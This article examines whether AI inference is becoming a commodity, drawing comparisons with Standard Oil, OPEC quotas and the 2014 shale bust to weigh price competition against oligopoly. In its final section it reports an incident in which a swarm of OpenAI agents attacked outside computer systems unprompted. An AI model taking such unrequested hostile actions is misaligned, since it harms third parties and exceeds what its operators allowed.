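# Commodification of AI inference: competition, oligopoly and the comparison with the oil industry

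## What AI inference is and why it is compared with oil

AI inference means running a trained artificial intelligence model to answer requests. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, or a company's software sends a contract to Anthropic's Claude for a summary, chips in a data centre perform inference. Before that, a developer trains the model by feeding it an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that text well. The developer then keeps adjusting them until the model follows instructions and solves problems. Training produces a file of parameters that can be reused to answer requests for as long as customers want the model.

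AI companies sell much of their inference by metered use, roughly as utilities sell electricity. That has led economists, investors and the companies' own executives to ask whether inference will become a commodity, a product so similar from one seller to the next that buyers choose mainly on price.

Inference is measured in tokens, each about a word or part of one. A model reads a request as a string of tokens and writes its answer one token at a time, doing a new round of computation for each. Sellers usually quote a price per million tokens and charge more for the tokens the model writes than for those it reads. Suppose a seller charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, which are invented but plausible prices. A question of 1,500 tokens with an answer of 500 then costs $0.003 plus $0.005, or less than a cent. Customers with a monthly subscription don't see a per-token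 price, but the company still bears the cost of every token.

People also compare tokens with barrels of oil partly because tokens have a physical side. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) define the token as a physical quantity that takes a measurable amount of energy to produce, and they draw up a balance sheet of global token supply and demand.

### The four layers

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), divides the industry into four layers: microprocessing hardware, cloud computing, algorithmic models and applications. Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models. Applications range from ChatGPT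 to a law firm's search tool that sends its questions to another company's model. Some companies span several layers. Google is the most obvious example, since it designs chips, owns data centres, trains its Gemini models and builds them into its search engine.

Competition in AI varies a good deal between layers of the industry. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found fierce competition among the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build. Splitting Infinity's *Economic futures for LLM inference* puts the number of companies able to produce leading models at roughly a dozen. It describes chip production as a "serial monopoly", a chain of dominant suppliers that each add a markup before selling to the next. A company that sells inference is at the end of that chain and pays all the markups.

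### Two comparisons with oil

People compare AI with oil at two different layers and don't always say which they mean.

One comparison with oil concerns compute, the processing power that chips supply. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced plans for a market in compute futures, and its chief executive, Terry Duffy, called compute "the new oil of the 21st century". A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. An airline can buy oil futures to manage its fuel bill, as Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026) explained, and an AI company could use compute futures to manage its chip bill. Under CME Group's August plan, each contract would represent a month's rent of an Nvidia H100 or the newer B200. GARP (2026) reported a rival plan from Intercontinental Exchange.

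In September Campbell reported, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, that CME would miss its October launch date because it would not have approval from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator. By late October the regulator had received more than 100 responses to its consultation on such contracts, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. Another difficulty is that rented chips are only partly uniform. Rents vary with the chip, the location and the contract terms, and companies negotiate many of the large deals in private, as EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) noted. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, also wants futures on token prices, and offers the Brent oil benchmark as one example of how to design a reference price.

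The other comparison concerns models, and it is about who survives in the market. Buyers of crude oil care little who pumped it, yet finding and pumping it takes a great deal of capital. Writers have drawn on different stretches of oil's history here, from Standard Oil's hold on American refining to the shale bust of the 2010s, which two industry observers set beside the AI boom in Axios' *The 2010s oil bust could tell us AI's future* (2025). (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a separate claim about energy, that the cost of AI will fall towards it.)

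### Costs, and how many sellers they allow

Suppose a publisher spends $20,000 on writing and laying out a guidebook and then $3 on printing each copy. The $20,000 is a fixed cost, because it stays the same however many copies the publisher prints. The $3 is the marginal cost, the cost of printing one more copy. The average cost per copy is $23 for 1,000 copies and $4 for 20,000. Economists use the term economies of scale for this fall in average cost as output grows.

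Training a model is like writing a book, and inference is like printing copies. The technology analyst Benedict Evans makes the same division in *Ways to think about token pricing* (2026), and concludes that a lab with enough revenue could cover its training costs. He also notes that the fit is imperfect. Labs train a new model a couple of times a year, so the "fixed" cost recurs, and nobody knows how large it will be next time. The marginal cost is also substantial. Telephone companies laying optical fibre spent most of the money on digging the trench once, whereas an AI company needs more chips as its usage grows.

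Costs of this kind limit the number of sellers. If one ferry can carry all the traffic to an island, a second operator means paying for a boat that isn't needed. The ferry service is then a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. If the island grows until it needs three boats, three operators can make a living, and each will notice at once when another cuts its fare. The market is then an oligopoly, which has so few sellers that each one's decisions affect the price.

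Economists have two standard models of how a few sellers behave, both from nineteenth-century France. In Joseph Bertrand's model, sellers compete on price. For example, two stalls on a beach sell the same bottled water, which costs each of them 50 cents. If one charges a dollar, the other can charge 95 cents and take every customer. The first then drops its price to 90 cents, and the undercutting continues until both charge 50 cents. In this model, two sellers are enough to bring the price down to marginal cost.

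In Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, sellers choose quantities. Strawberry growers decide in spring how much to plant, and in summer the price settles wherever the whole crop finds buyers. Let the price be $10 minus one cent for every basket on the market, and let each basket cost $1 to grow. Each grower takes the others' planting as given and stops where one more basket would add less to takings than it costs. With *n* identical growers this gives a price of (10 + *n*)/(*n* + 1) dollars, and these earnings for each grower before rent:

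| Growers | Price per basket | Earnings of each, before rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | $2,025 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $900 |
| 3 | $3.25 | $506 |
| 4 | $2.80 | $324 |

If a field also has a fixed cost of $500 a season, three growers can just cover it. A fourth would push each grower's earnings down to $324, less than the field costs, so the fourth stays out and the price remains at more than three times the cost of growing a basket. At 50 cents a bottle, neither beach seller earns anything towards the rent of a stall, so if stalls cost money, one of the two must eventually leave, and for the same reason fierce price competition doesn't last long where fixed costs are high.

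### The case that price falls to cost

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the writer Akash Kapur make the fullest argument from price competition in *Up the Stack* (July 2026). They admit that real sellers can easily escape Bertrand's result, because they usually differ in some way that lets them charge more, but they think inference is an unusually pure case. At least three companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) make models that perform similarly, and customers can check this on hundreds of public benchmarks. A cheaper model is good enough for a growing share of work. The labs' costs are similar. A data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, so no lab has the kind of local monopoly that railways once had. Collusion looks unlikely as long as customers could move to weaker models instead. Customers can also switch suppliers easily, since routing software can send the same request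 to any of them.

They support the theory with the history of railways, electricity, telecoms and aviation, where the companies that built the capacity ended up with thin margins and many went bankrupt. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for much of this in the first three industries, which would make them a weaker precedent for AI. They also don't think higher volume will make up for the labs' thin margins. If investors put $4–8 trillion into AI infrastructure and want to recover it over five years at a net margin of 5%, the industry needs $16–32 trillion of revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP.

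The investor David Cahn had stated a similar rule about rented chips two years before, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted. Cahn wrote that competition almost always drives prices down to marginal cost in businesses with high fixed costs and low marginal costs, such as airlines, if there is no monopoly or oligopoly.

### The case for a few producers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects an oligopoly. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he named Cournot's model and predicted "three, maybe four" companies, as in cloud computing. He argued that a newcomer with $100 billion would still need the rare skill to spend it well, and that its entry would reduce the profits that attracted it. He therefore expects entry to stop early and margins to stay well above zero without being astronomical.

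Amodei explained today's losses with round numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, so it makes $2 billion over its life. Each model is profitable, but the company loses money because it is already spending $10 billion on the next one. On his account, the losses last only until training budgets level off.

Patel objected that a lab's margin depends on how much better its model is than the next best, so a lab that stopped improving would have about two months of profit left. Amodei answered that improvements would continue at a steady level of spending. He accepted one serious counter-argument, that if AI models learn to build AI models, the ability could spread to everybody, but he thought that would commoditise the whole economy at once.

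Chip manufacturing is the best precedent for concentration. Evans notes that the cost of a leading-edge factory doubles about every four years, and the number of companies making the most advanced chips has fallen from dozens to effectively one.

Narayanan and Kapur count at least three companies at the frontier and Amodei expects three or four, but they disagree about how those few will behave. Amodei's appeal to the textbook is too quick, because having only three firms doesn't guarantee a margin. Two water sellers on the beach were enough to destroy it. His conclusion also requires either limits on capacity or models that differ, which he says they do, down to the kinds of coding each is good at. Capacity matters because a lab that undercuts its rivals needs enough chips to serve the customers it wins. If it must order them far ahead, it is closer to the strawberry grower than to the water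 seller. Evans says chips have been short since 2022 and a trillion dollars or more of data-centre spending is on the way. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to pass.

Their forecast also has a gap, because a lab that sells every token at marginal cost has no money left for training. They assume that the training race will slow and that the labs will then make their money from finished products built on the models.

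### Gahntz's grid

Much of this argument conflates whether the product is interchangeable with whether many firms can afford to make it. Wheat is interchangeable and grown by thousands of farmers, while large passenger jets differ from one another and very few companies can build them. In most countries a handful of carriers sell mobile data, and Evans observes that their share prices have stayed flat for twenty years while traffic multiplied. He concludes that margins can be high or low whether or not an industry is concentrated.

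In December 2026 Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, arranged the two questions in a grid. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) names each combination of answers.

| | Little capital needed | Much capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models interchangeable** | Generic AI | Brent Crude AI |
| **Models not interchangeable** | Specialized Frontiers | Big AI |

In Generic AI, the cost of training and running a capable model falls sharply and more companies catch up with the leaders. Models become like medicines whose patents have expired, and the money moves to applications and distribution.

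In Specialized Frontiers, general-purpose models also become largely interchangeable, but companies keep an advantage in particular fields where they hold data nobody else has or have become deeply established in an industry.

In the Big AI scenario, greater scale keeps producing better models. Each generation needs more computing, proprietary data and capital than the last, so only the largest technology companies can keep competing. Gahntz thinks that, of the four scenarios, only this one would justify the leading labs' valuations, because they could earn oligopoly profits.

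In Brent Crude AI, the leading models differ little, but only a few companies can afford to produce them, which makes it "a market for Exxon-scale companies". Value accumulates in the infrastructure beneath the models, and developers who build applications on top of them have an opportunity.

This outcome is named after Brent, the North Sea crude whose price serves as a reference for much of the world's oil trade. The oil comparison points to it because it combines a uniform product with very expensive production. Narayanan and Kapur's price war and Amodei's handful of comfortably profitable firms could both occur under these conditions. Gahntz expects the labs to do much worse here than under Big AI. Oil's record is more mixed, since its few large producers have at times held the price far above the cost of pumping and at other times competed until it fell towards that cost.

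## Standard Oil and how one firm came to dominate a uniform product

Standard Oil, the first company to dominate the oil business, was a refiner. John D. Rockefeller organised it in Cleveland in 1870, after a few years in the trade. It pumped no crude of its own until 1889, when it had already controlled most American refining for a decade. Its main product was kerosene, which by then people all over the United States burned in their lamps.

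Kerosene was nearly interchangeable. Standard charged more for its special brands but often filled them from the same barrels as its ordinary grade, according to The Observatory's *The Price of Oil*, a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's hostile 1904 history of the company. Sellers did differ in safety. Badly refined kerosene could explode in the lamp, and Rockefeller chose the name "Standard" partly to promise consistent quality, as the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* notes.

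Almost anyone with a little capital could start refining oil. In 1872 American refineries could process about 46,000 barrels a day, three times what customers were buying. Standard could process 1,500 barrels a day, equal to roughly a tenth of actual sales. By the end of the decade, Standard and its allies controlled nearly all refining. The table gives their share of refining, Tarbell's prices for refined oil at New York, and the margin over crude, which had to cover the refiner's transport, manufacturing and barrel costs.

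| Date | Share of US refining | Refined oil, cents per gallon | Margin over crude, cents per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–71 | about 10% | 24¼ (1871) | 15–20 (1870) |
| End of 1876 | about 90% | 29 | 20 |
| 1879–80 | 90–95% | 9⅜, then 12 (autumn 1880) | 5 (1879) |
| 1894 | over 80% | 5.19 | about 3 |

The price fell by nearly four-fifths while the industry went from many sellers to one, but a good part of the fall came from cheaper crude, and most of the rest came before Standard's control was complete. In June 1872 refined oil sold for 23 cents, of which 13.6 cents was margin. By 1879 the margin was down to 5 cents, as railways competed for freight, pipes replaced wagons at the wells, and independent refiners fought back. It never went below that level in the next ten years, when Standard was in control, and fell again only when Russian oil and a German importer threatened Standard's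 European trade. An internal report to Standard's trustees instead credited the company's economies, which it said had saved consumers $2.7 million in 1889. Tarbell was not neutral (her brother was treasurer of Pure Oil, a leading rival), but her price series comes from trade publications, and the timing favours her view that competition lowered the margin.

### Buying the rivals

Nobody disputes that Standard became dominant through acquisitions. The government counted 123 refineries among Standard's purchases, and about half of all the company's acquisitions came after 1879. Standard dismantled at least 75 of the refineries and concentrated a much larger output in 20 plants.

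Standard Oil had first tried to limit output through agreements with other refiners. An association of refiners raised the price this way in late 1872, but collapsed the next summer because members kept producing more than they had promised. A second agreement, in 1876, shows why they did. Scofield, Shurmer and Teagle, a Cleveland firm, agreed to make only 85,000 barrels a year, though it had the capacity for 180,000. Its profit rose from 34 cents a barrel to $2.52, which tempted it to make a few thousand extra. Owning the refineries removed this incentive, because a plant that belonged to Standard had no separate owner to gain from exceeding a quota.

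The economist John McGee (1958) argued in *Predatory Price Cutting* that Standard Oil came to dominate refining mainly by buying its rivals, and that the sellers usually did well from the sales. David Reighard, a Pittsburgh refiner, sold Standard three refineries in succession. The last two had cost him $200,000 to $250,000 each, and Standard paid him more than $1.2 million for those two, mostly in its own certificates. He said the bonus was as much as he could have earned in 15 or 20 years.

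Terms like Reighard's also gave people a reason to build refineries. The number of competing refineries rose from 38 in 1895 to 123 by 1906. Buying rivals could not have kept Standard dominant for thirty years unless something else held newcomers back or made existing owners willing to sell.

### What large refineries saved

One possible explanation for Standard Oil's dominance is efficiency. In the 1880s a partnership could open a Cleveland refinery for $8,000 to $10,000 and process 200 barrels a day. By 1908 Standard's plant at Whiting, Indiana, could process 25,000 to 30,000 barrels a day. Bigger plants made it worthwhile to recover by-products that small refiners threw away, and waste fell from as much as a tenth of the crude to almost nothing.

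These savings were small next to the other costs of a gallon. Tarbell put the cost of making and loading refined oil at about half a cent a gallon around 1904, against 2½ cents for the barrel it went into. A refiner whose plant cost twice as much to run would have been half a cent a gallon behind, which mattered because, according to *The Standard Oil Trust*, about 0.7 cents a gallon separated a 10% return from no profit. Still, an Ohio independent with a 1,000-barrel-a-day refinery that had cost $150,000 was clearing $83 a day in 1904, or about 17% a year if it ran for 300 days. Gulf, a newcomer, had a refinery larger than Standard's at Whiting. Economies of scale explain why the 200-barrel plants closed, but not why one company owned nearly all the large ones. Standard itself saw no need to concentrate its refining in one or two plants.

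### Railway rates

Transporting oil cost more than refining it, and Standard had a clearer advantage in transport. From 1868 Rockefeller's firm received rebates, partial refunds of the published freight rate. Later it also received drawbacks, payments from the railway on oil that its competitors shipped.

Some of this was an ordinary bulk discount. *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (Crane, 2012) examines the best-known bargain, with the Lake Shore Railroad. Rockefeller promised 60 carloads a day. The railroad said it could then run whole trains of oil, which would cut a car's round trip between Cleveland and New York from thirty days to ten. It would need 600 cars instead of 1,800, reducing its investment from $900,000 to $300,000. Standard also took on the fire risk and supplied its own loading equipment.

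In 1871 the railways and a few refiners drew up a scheme called the South Improvement Company. On a published rate of $2.00 a barrel, a favoured refiner would get back 50 cents on each barrel of its own oil and another 50 cents on every barrel an outsider shipped. Tarbell estimated that a refiner then made about 52 cents a barrel, so the rebate on its own oil nearly equalled its profit. Producers in the oil regions revolted and the scheme never operated, but within months most of Cleveland's refiners had sold to Standard. Standard later argued that some of these purchases came before the contract was signed in January 1872. Crane answers that the terms were settled by late 1871, and that Rockefeller used them to persuade the other refiners to sell.

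Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railways helped Standard become such a powerful customer because it policed a cartel for them. The railways had agreed how to divide the oil traffic, but each could gain by secretly undercutting the others. Standard moved its own shipments between lines until every railway had its agreed share, so cheating brought no extra traffic. In return, the railways helped Standard acquire refineries and kept new ones out. On this account, the monopoly began in transport, where entry was hard, and Standard enforced it through refining, where entry was easy.

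Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls this the dominant theory but thinks Standard's success is still poorly understood. In the main reply, the economists Michael Reksulak and William Shughart see the rebates as Standard's share of savings it had created. Rebates were common, and one Pittsburgh-area refiner testified that everybody got drawbacks in those days. The Cato Institute notes that Rockefeller was already a leading refiner before his first rebate. He also built tank cars that the railways were reluctant to pay for.

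Crane thinks the savings justified only part of the discount. Nobody has shown that the rebates were proportional to the savings, not even Standard's lawyers, who had every reason to do so. Granitz and Klein add that a refiner with a purely cost-based advantage would not have needed to stop the railways from giving discounts to others. The drawbacks are the hardest part to defend. The New York Central paid Standard 18 cents a barrel for warehousing oil from Standard's rivals, which may have been a fair fee, plus a tenth of the freight, which was unrelated to how much warehouse space the oil used.

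By 1877 Standard was powerful enough to fight the railways. When an affiliate of the Pennsylvania Railroad went into refining, Rockefeller moved his freight to other lines. The Pennsylvania, which depended on him for most of its oil traffic, fought a price war and lost. Standard bought the affiliate's assets, including the last big network of gathering pipes in the oil regions that it didn't already control.

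### Pipelines

Long-distance pipelines made the railways much less important. Independents built the first one to the coast, the Tidewater line, at the end of the 1870s. Standard responded by buying or allying with all but one of the refineries the line was supposed to supply, and then built pipelines of its own.

For some 25 years Standard charged outsiders 20 cents a barrel to gather crude and 40 cents to carry it to New York. Tarbell estimated that the service cost Standard 10 to 12 cents. The difference is more than a cent a gallon, over twice the whole cost of refining and more than enough to wipe out a competitor's profit. The Ohio independent lost money on every gallon it exported, and survived by selling naphtha, better lamp oil and by-products. Tarbell was a critic of Standard, but its advantage would still be large unless her estimate was badly wrong. Pure Oil, Gulf and the Texas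 Company, among the few rivals to grow big, built large pipeline systems of their own.

### Selling below cost

McGee went through the record of the government's lawsuit against Standard, more than 11,000 pages of testimony and exhibits, and reported that he could not find one refiner that Standard had forced out by predatory pricing. Predatory pricing means selling below cost until competitors leave and then raising the price, and it is the popular explanation for how Standard ruined its rivals.

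He also argued that selling below cost to drive out rivals made no sense. If Standard sold 75 of every 100 barrels in a town and cut the price to a dollar below cost, it would lose $75 for every $25 its rivals lost together. To push the price lower, it would have to serve more customers and so lose more. Rivals could shut temporarily and leave Standard with the losses. If one went bankrupt, someone could buy its refinery and reopen it once the price recovered. Buying the rival at the start would bring monopoly profits at once. When a Standard manager threatened the Cornplanter refinery with a price war, Cornplanter's manager replied that he would cut prices for 200 miles around and "make you sell the stuff".

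McGee's article became very influential, and in 1986 the Supreme Court cited it to support the view that firms rarely try predatory pricing. Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, objects that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, which is the only way to show that it did not sell below them. McGee instead treated a Standard employee's denial as conclusive. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, read the same record and found considerable evidence of predation. Standard's manager in Minnesota had admitted losing money there for most of 1903 and 1904. In St Louis in 1896, Standard's local arm went from a profit of 2.4 cents a gallon to a loss of 1.3 cents to attack new competitors, according to a 1907 federal report that McGee never mentions. Leslie admits that Dalton and Esposito's definition of predation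 is too loose, since it would also cover an efficient firm that undercuts its rivals without ever selling at a loss, but the Minnesota and St Louis cases also meet the stricter test of selling at a loss.

McGee was wrong that Standard never used predatory pricing, but he was probably right that it didn't build the monopoly. The dated cases come almost entirely from the 1890s and later, when Standard had held most of refining for over ten years, so they look like defence. McGee's arithmetic also leaves out the effect a price war in one town may have elsewhere. Standard sold in hundreds of local markets, and taking losses in a few of them could deter newcomers in the rest or push a rival into a truce. In Boston, Cornplanter and Standard ended their price war by dividing the market, and the price rose from 6.5 to 10 cents within days. Using the tactic across a larger market was expensive. Standard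 held export prices down for about two years from late 1892 to break a group of independents, and gave up with most of them still in business.

### The breakup

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* on May 15, 1911. It held that antitrust law forbids only "unreasonable or undue" restraints of trade, and that Standard's combination was one. The Court gave Standard six months to split up, and it became 34 companies, including the ancestors of ExxonMobil and Chevron.

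By then Standard's share of refining had slipped below 70%. New fields had opened in Texas, Gulf and Texaco had grown alongside them, and from 1910 gasoline outsold kerosene. The breakup did not visibly lower prices. Gasoline rose from 9.5 cents a gallon in October 1911 to 17 cents in January 1913, though the spread of the motor car probably explains much of the increase. The same shareholders owned all the new companies, and Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million to more than $900 million by the end of 1913.

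### What carries over to AI

The bulk discount carries over to AI most directly. A lab that commits to large blocks of chips and cloud capacity years ahead offers its supplier steady volume and fuller use of expensive equipment, as Rockefeller offered the Lake Shore. A smaller lab would pay more per token to run the same model. It is as hard now as it was then to establish whether such discounts exceed the supplier's savings, because the companies negotiate these deals in private. The drawback has no obvious counterpart, which would be something like Nvidia paying OpenAI a fee on every chip that Anthropic bought.

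Pipelines have a closer parallel in the ownership of chips and data centres. A company that rents computing to other labs while selling its own models is in the position Standard held with its pipelines, because it gets at cost what its competitors buy at a markup. Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT's Sloan School of Management, thinks such bottlenecks don't last, because they are physical and visible, and high prices attract investors to build around them. In oil, investors eventually did, but Standard's pipeline charge stayed the same for about a quarter of a century.

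Catalini also compares the AI labs to the railways, which had heavy fixed costs and tended to ruin each other in price wars. In his comparison, Standard Oil's counterpart is any enterprise that controls valuable demand and can send it elsewhere. This fits the economics better than calling a lab "the next Standard Oil", because much of Rockefeller's early power came from being a customer who could switch railways. However, the comparison only works when customers are very large. Standard supplied most of the Pennsylvania Railroad's oil traffic, and a lab with thousands of mid-sized customers is much less exposed to losing any one of them.

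Standard Oil's local price-cutting would be hard to repeat in AI inference. Standard could lose money in St Louis while keeping its prices up in towns where it had no competitor, but a data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, so a lab that wants to undercut a rival has to cut prices across most of its market. Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* compares Standard with technology platforms that sell below cost and raise prices once their users can't easily leave. It is doubtful that sellers of plain tokens could raise prices this way, because routing software makes it easy for customers to switch.

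Standard Oil had to keep buying competitors because a newcomer could enter refining with only a few thousand dollars. A leading AI model costs billions to train, so a dominant lab would face far fewer newcomers. It would also face much stricter merger law than Standard did in the 1870s. Standard bought and tore down at least 75 refineries, but a lab couldn't eliminate an open-weight model by buying its developer, because everyone who had downloaded the model would still have it.

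## OPEC, the shale bust and the idea of an AI cartel

American refiners agreed to limit their output in the 1870s, but they kept breaking the agreement until Standard Oil bought them. Oil-producing countries couldn't buy one another's oilfields, so to keep the price of crude high they had to make quotas work between sovereign states.

The founders of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) had a model in Texas. Drillers found the giant East Texas field in 1930, and its many owners pumped so fast that by 1931 some crude was selling for about ten cents a barrel. The state's oil regulator, the Texas Railroad Commission, limited what each well could produce. Producers smuggled out the excess until 1935, when Congress banned shipping it across state lines. After that, the commission's limits steadied the American price for more than thirty years. Venezuela's oil minister,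 Juan Pablo Pérez Alfonzo, had studied the system, and in 1960 he helped found OPEC, whose first members were Venezuela, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. OPEC began setting output quotas in 1982.

### Why quotas raise the price, and why members break them

Saudi Arabia's state oil company spends about $3 to lift a barrel of oil. Since 2010, a barrel has usually sold for between $40 and $110. OPEC tries to preserve the gap between cost and price by selling less than it could. Drivers and airlines can't quickly replace oil, so withholding a few per cent of supply can raise the price sharply.

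The table shows what three strawberry growers gain by forming a cartel and why each is tempted to cheat, with the same demand and costs as in the Cournot example.

| | Baskets from each grower | Price | Earnings of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 225 | $3.25 | $506 |
| All keep to a quota | 150 | $5.50 | $675 |
| One grower cheats | 300 from the cheat, 150 from the others | $4.00 | $900 for the cheat, $450 for the others |

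Cheating brings in an extra $225 in the first season. If all three then go back to 225 baskets, the cheat earns $169 a season less than under the quota, and after two such seasons has lost more than it gained. A quota can therefore hold if cheating is discovered quickly and the members can afford to wait, but a government with salaries to pay next month often can't.

OPEC has no court and levies no fines. It checks its members' output against estimates from trade publications and consultancies. The political scientist Jeff Colgan calculated that members produced above their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. Saudi Arabia provided much of the discipline by cutting its own output to offset the others' overproduction. Its output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 2.5 million in the summer of 1985. It then started selling freely again, and within months the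 price fell from about $30 a barrel to little more than $10.

### Shale and the collapse of 2014

Producers who never joined a cartel can weaken it, as can members who cheat. Shale is a dense rock that holds oil too tightly for an ordinary well to extract. In the 2000s American companies learned to drill sideways through it and crack it with high-pressure water, a technique called fracking. Oil at more than $100 a barrel funded extensive drilling, and US crude output rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to nearly 9 million in 2014.

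An offshore field can take a decade to develop, but a company can drill and complete a shale well in a few months, and the well produces most of its oil in the first few years. Shale output therefore follows the price closely. If OPEC cut production to raise the price, American drillers could sell more within a year and take the customers OPEC had given up. There were far too many drillers to bring into a quota, and American law would have forbidden them to join one.

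By mid-2014 the world was producing more oil than it used, and the price was falling. OPEC's ministers met in Vienna on 27 November and left their production ceiling at 30 million barrels a day. Ali al-Naimi, the Saudi oil minister, argued that it made no sense for the cheapest producers to cut back in order to rescue expensive ones. These are monthly averages for Brent crude and for American output:

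| Month | Brent, dollars per barrel | US crude output, million barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 112 | 8.7 |
| January 2015 | 48 | 9.3 |
| April 2015 | 60 | 9.6 |
| January 2016 | 31 | 9.2 |
| September 2016 | 47 | 8.5 |
| December 2017 | 64 | 10.0 |

The surplus in 2015 was only about 2% of world consumption, yet it cut the price by nearly three-quarters. American output kept growing for months after the collapse began, because companies had already paid for their wells and needed cash to pay their lenders. The number of US oil rigs fell from about 1,600 to just over 300, but drillers learned to get more from each well. In late 2016 OPEC relented and cut output, this time with Russia and other non-members. The price recovered, and American production passed its old peak a year later.

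The bust hurt shale investors much more than it hurt oil production. The law firm Haynes and Boone counted 114 bankruptcies among North American oil and gas producers in 2015 and 2016, and about 250 by the end of 2020. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2020 that the American shale industry had spent about $300 billion more than it took in since 2010. In most of the bankruptcies, creditors took over the company and the wells kept pumping, so the losses removed very little oil from the market.

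### Currie and Gladwyn's comparison

Jeff Currie, an analyst at the investment firm Carlyle, and Henry Gladwyn, a managing partner at OMERS Ventures, both saw this pattern in AI in 2025. Currie argued that technology companies used to own little besides ideas and now own data centres and power plants. In a passage that Axios quoted, he wrote that "Big Tech AI is now producing a physical commodity" and has to balance supply and demand as an energy company does. He thought the story could look "eerily similar" if low-cost Chinese computing, together with cheaper suppliers in other countries, played the role that low-cost Saudi oil had played.

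Gladwyn (2025), in *The shape of the AI boom is shale*, argues that each improvement in chips or software makes AI capacity more productive, which attracts more investment, until capacity overtakes demand. He expects China to push prices down with subsidised power, cheap state finance, domestically made chips and freely available models. His forecast has four phases. First, owners of scarce equipment make large profits. Second, efficiency and Chinese competition bring costs down and squeeze the smaller independents. Third, Western governments offer long contracts and introduce certification rules, and consolidation begins. Fourth, the industry becomes a regulated oligopoly of cloud companies, power suppliers and certified data-centre operators. He calls the system of Western support the "technodollar", after the petrodollar arrangements under which countries priced oil in dollars, and he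 thinks companies inside it will earn a return even in a glut.

Token prices fell in 2026, as Gladwyn's second phase requires, but chips were still scarce, so the fall didn't come from the kind of overcapacity that ruined the shale companies. He also slightly exaggerates when he writes that Saudi Arabia flooded the market in 2014 to bankrupt American producers. Saudi Arabia mostly declined to cut production, and then raised it by less than a million barrels a day. The oil price dropped so far partly because Saudi Arabia had stopped holding it up, and nobody has been restricting the supply of AI computing in the same way.

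China also doesn't fit the Saudi role well. Saudi Arabia could ship as much cheap crude as its buyers wanted, but by Gladwyn's own description, China can't yet match the leading chips or models, so it has less computing to sell abroad. It can still affect the price by publishing good models, which American companies can run on American chips.

Currie himself pointed out another difference, that nobody in the shale years talked about monopoly as people now do about generative AI. Axios added that oil companies serve a market whose size is largely known and which grows slowly, while demand for AI has been growing exponentially. Faster demand growth shortens a glut considerably. World oil demand grows by a little over 1% a year, so a surplus of 2% takes well over a year to absorb if nobody cuts production. If demand for computing doubled every year, the market would absorb a surplus of 50% in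 about seven months. The danger for AI companies is that demand growth slows after they have ordered their chips.

### Oil keeps and chip-hours don't

In *What if AI is not the new oil?*, a 2026 column for Information Age, Jason Murphy notes that fuel is a rival good, meaning that fifty litres sold to one driver can't go to another. Heavy use of AI is rival too, because it occupies chips that could be serving someone else. Unlike unsold fuel, however, unsold chip time can't be stored for later.

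A country that leaves a $60 barrel of oil in the ground and sells it for the same price ten years later loses the interest on the money, about $23 in today's value at 5% a year. It loses less if the price has risen, and may gain, but an hour of computing that nobody uses cannot be sold later.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to buy and install, works for five years and uses eight cents' worth of electricity an hour (invented but plausible figures). Leaving it idle for a year saves about $700 in electricity but wastes a fifth of its working life, which cost $6,000. Its remaining hours will also sell for less, because newer chips will do the same work at lower cost. The owner is therefore better off accepting any price above eight cents an hour than switching the chip off, although a price of eight cents recovers none of the purchase cost. Indebted shale companies kept pumping for the same reason.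 But a shale field's output soon falls sharply without new drilling, which shrinks a glut. Chips can keep working for years after companies stop buying new ones, so a glut of computing could last longer.

Oil above ground can briefly behave like this. In April 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and the storage tanks at the main American delivery point were nearly full, oil futures closed at minus $37 a barrel, which meant sellers were paying others to take the oil.

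An AI producer that wanted to withhold supply would do best to order fewer chips, just as a strawberry grower plants less instead of letting fruit rot. Once it has the chips, it can still sell fewer tokens without leaving them idle by moving them from serving customers to training new models. A cartel of AI labs would need to monitor both chip orders and the split between training and inference. The split would be harder to monitor than oil exports, because outsiders can count tankers but cannot see how a lab uses its chips.

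### The "AI OPEC" of September 2026

People began to talk about an AI cartel because of a safety proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, as models helped to build their successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and accepted that some of this would legally require government support. Anthropic and OpenAI had both backed a petition for regulation to pace development. Semafor reported that 1,224 AI workers had signed it.

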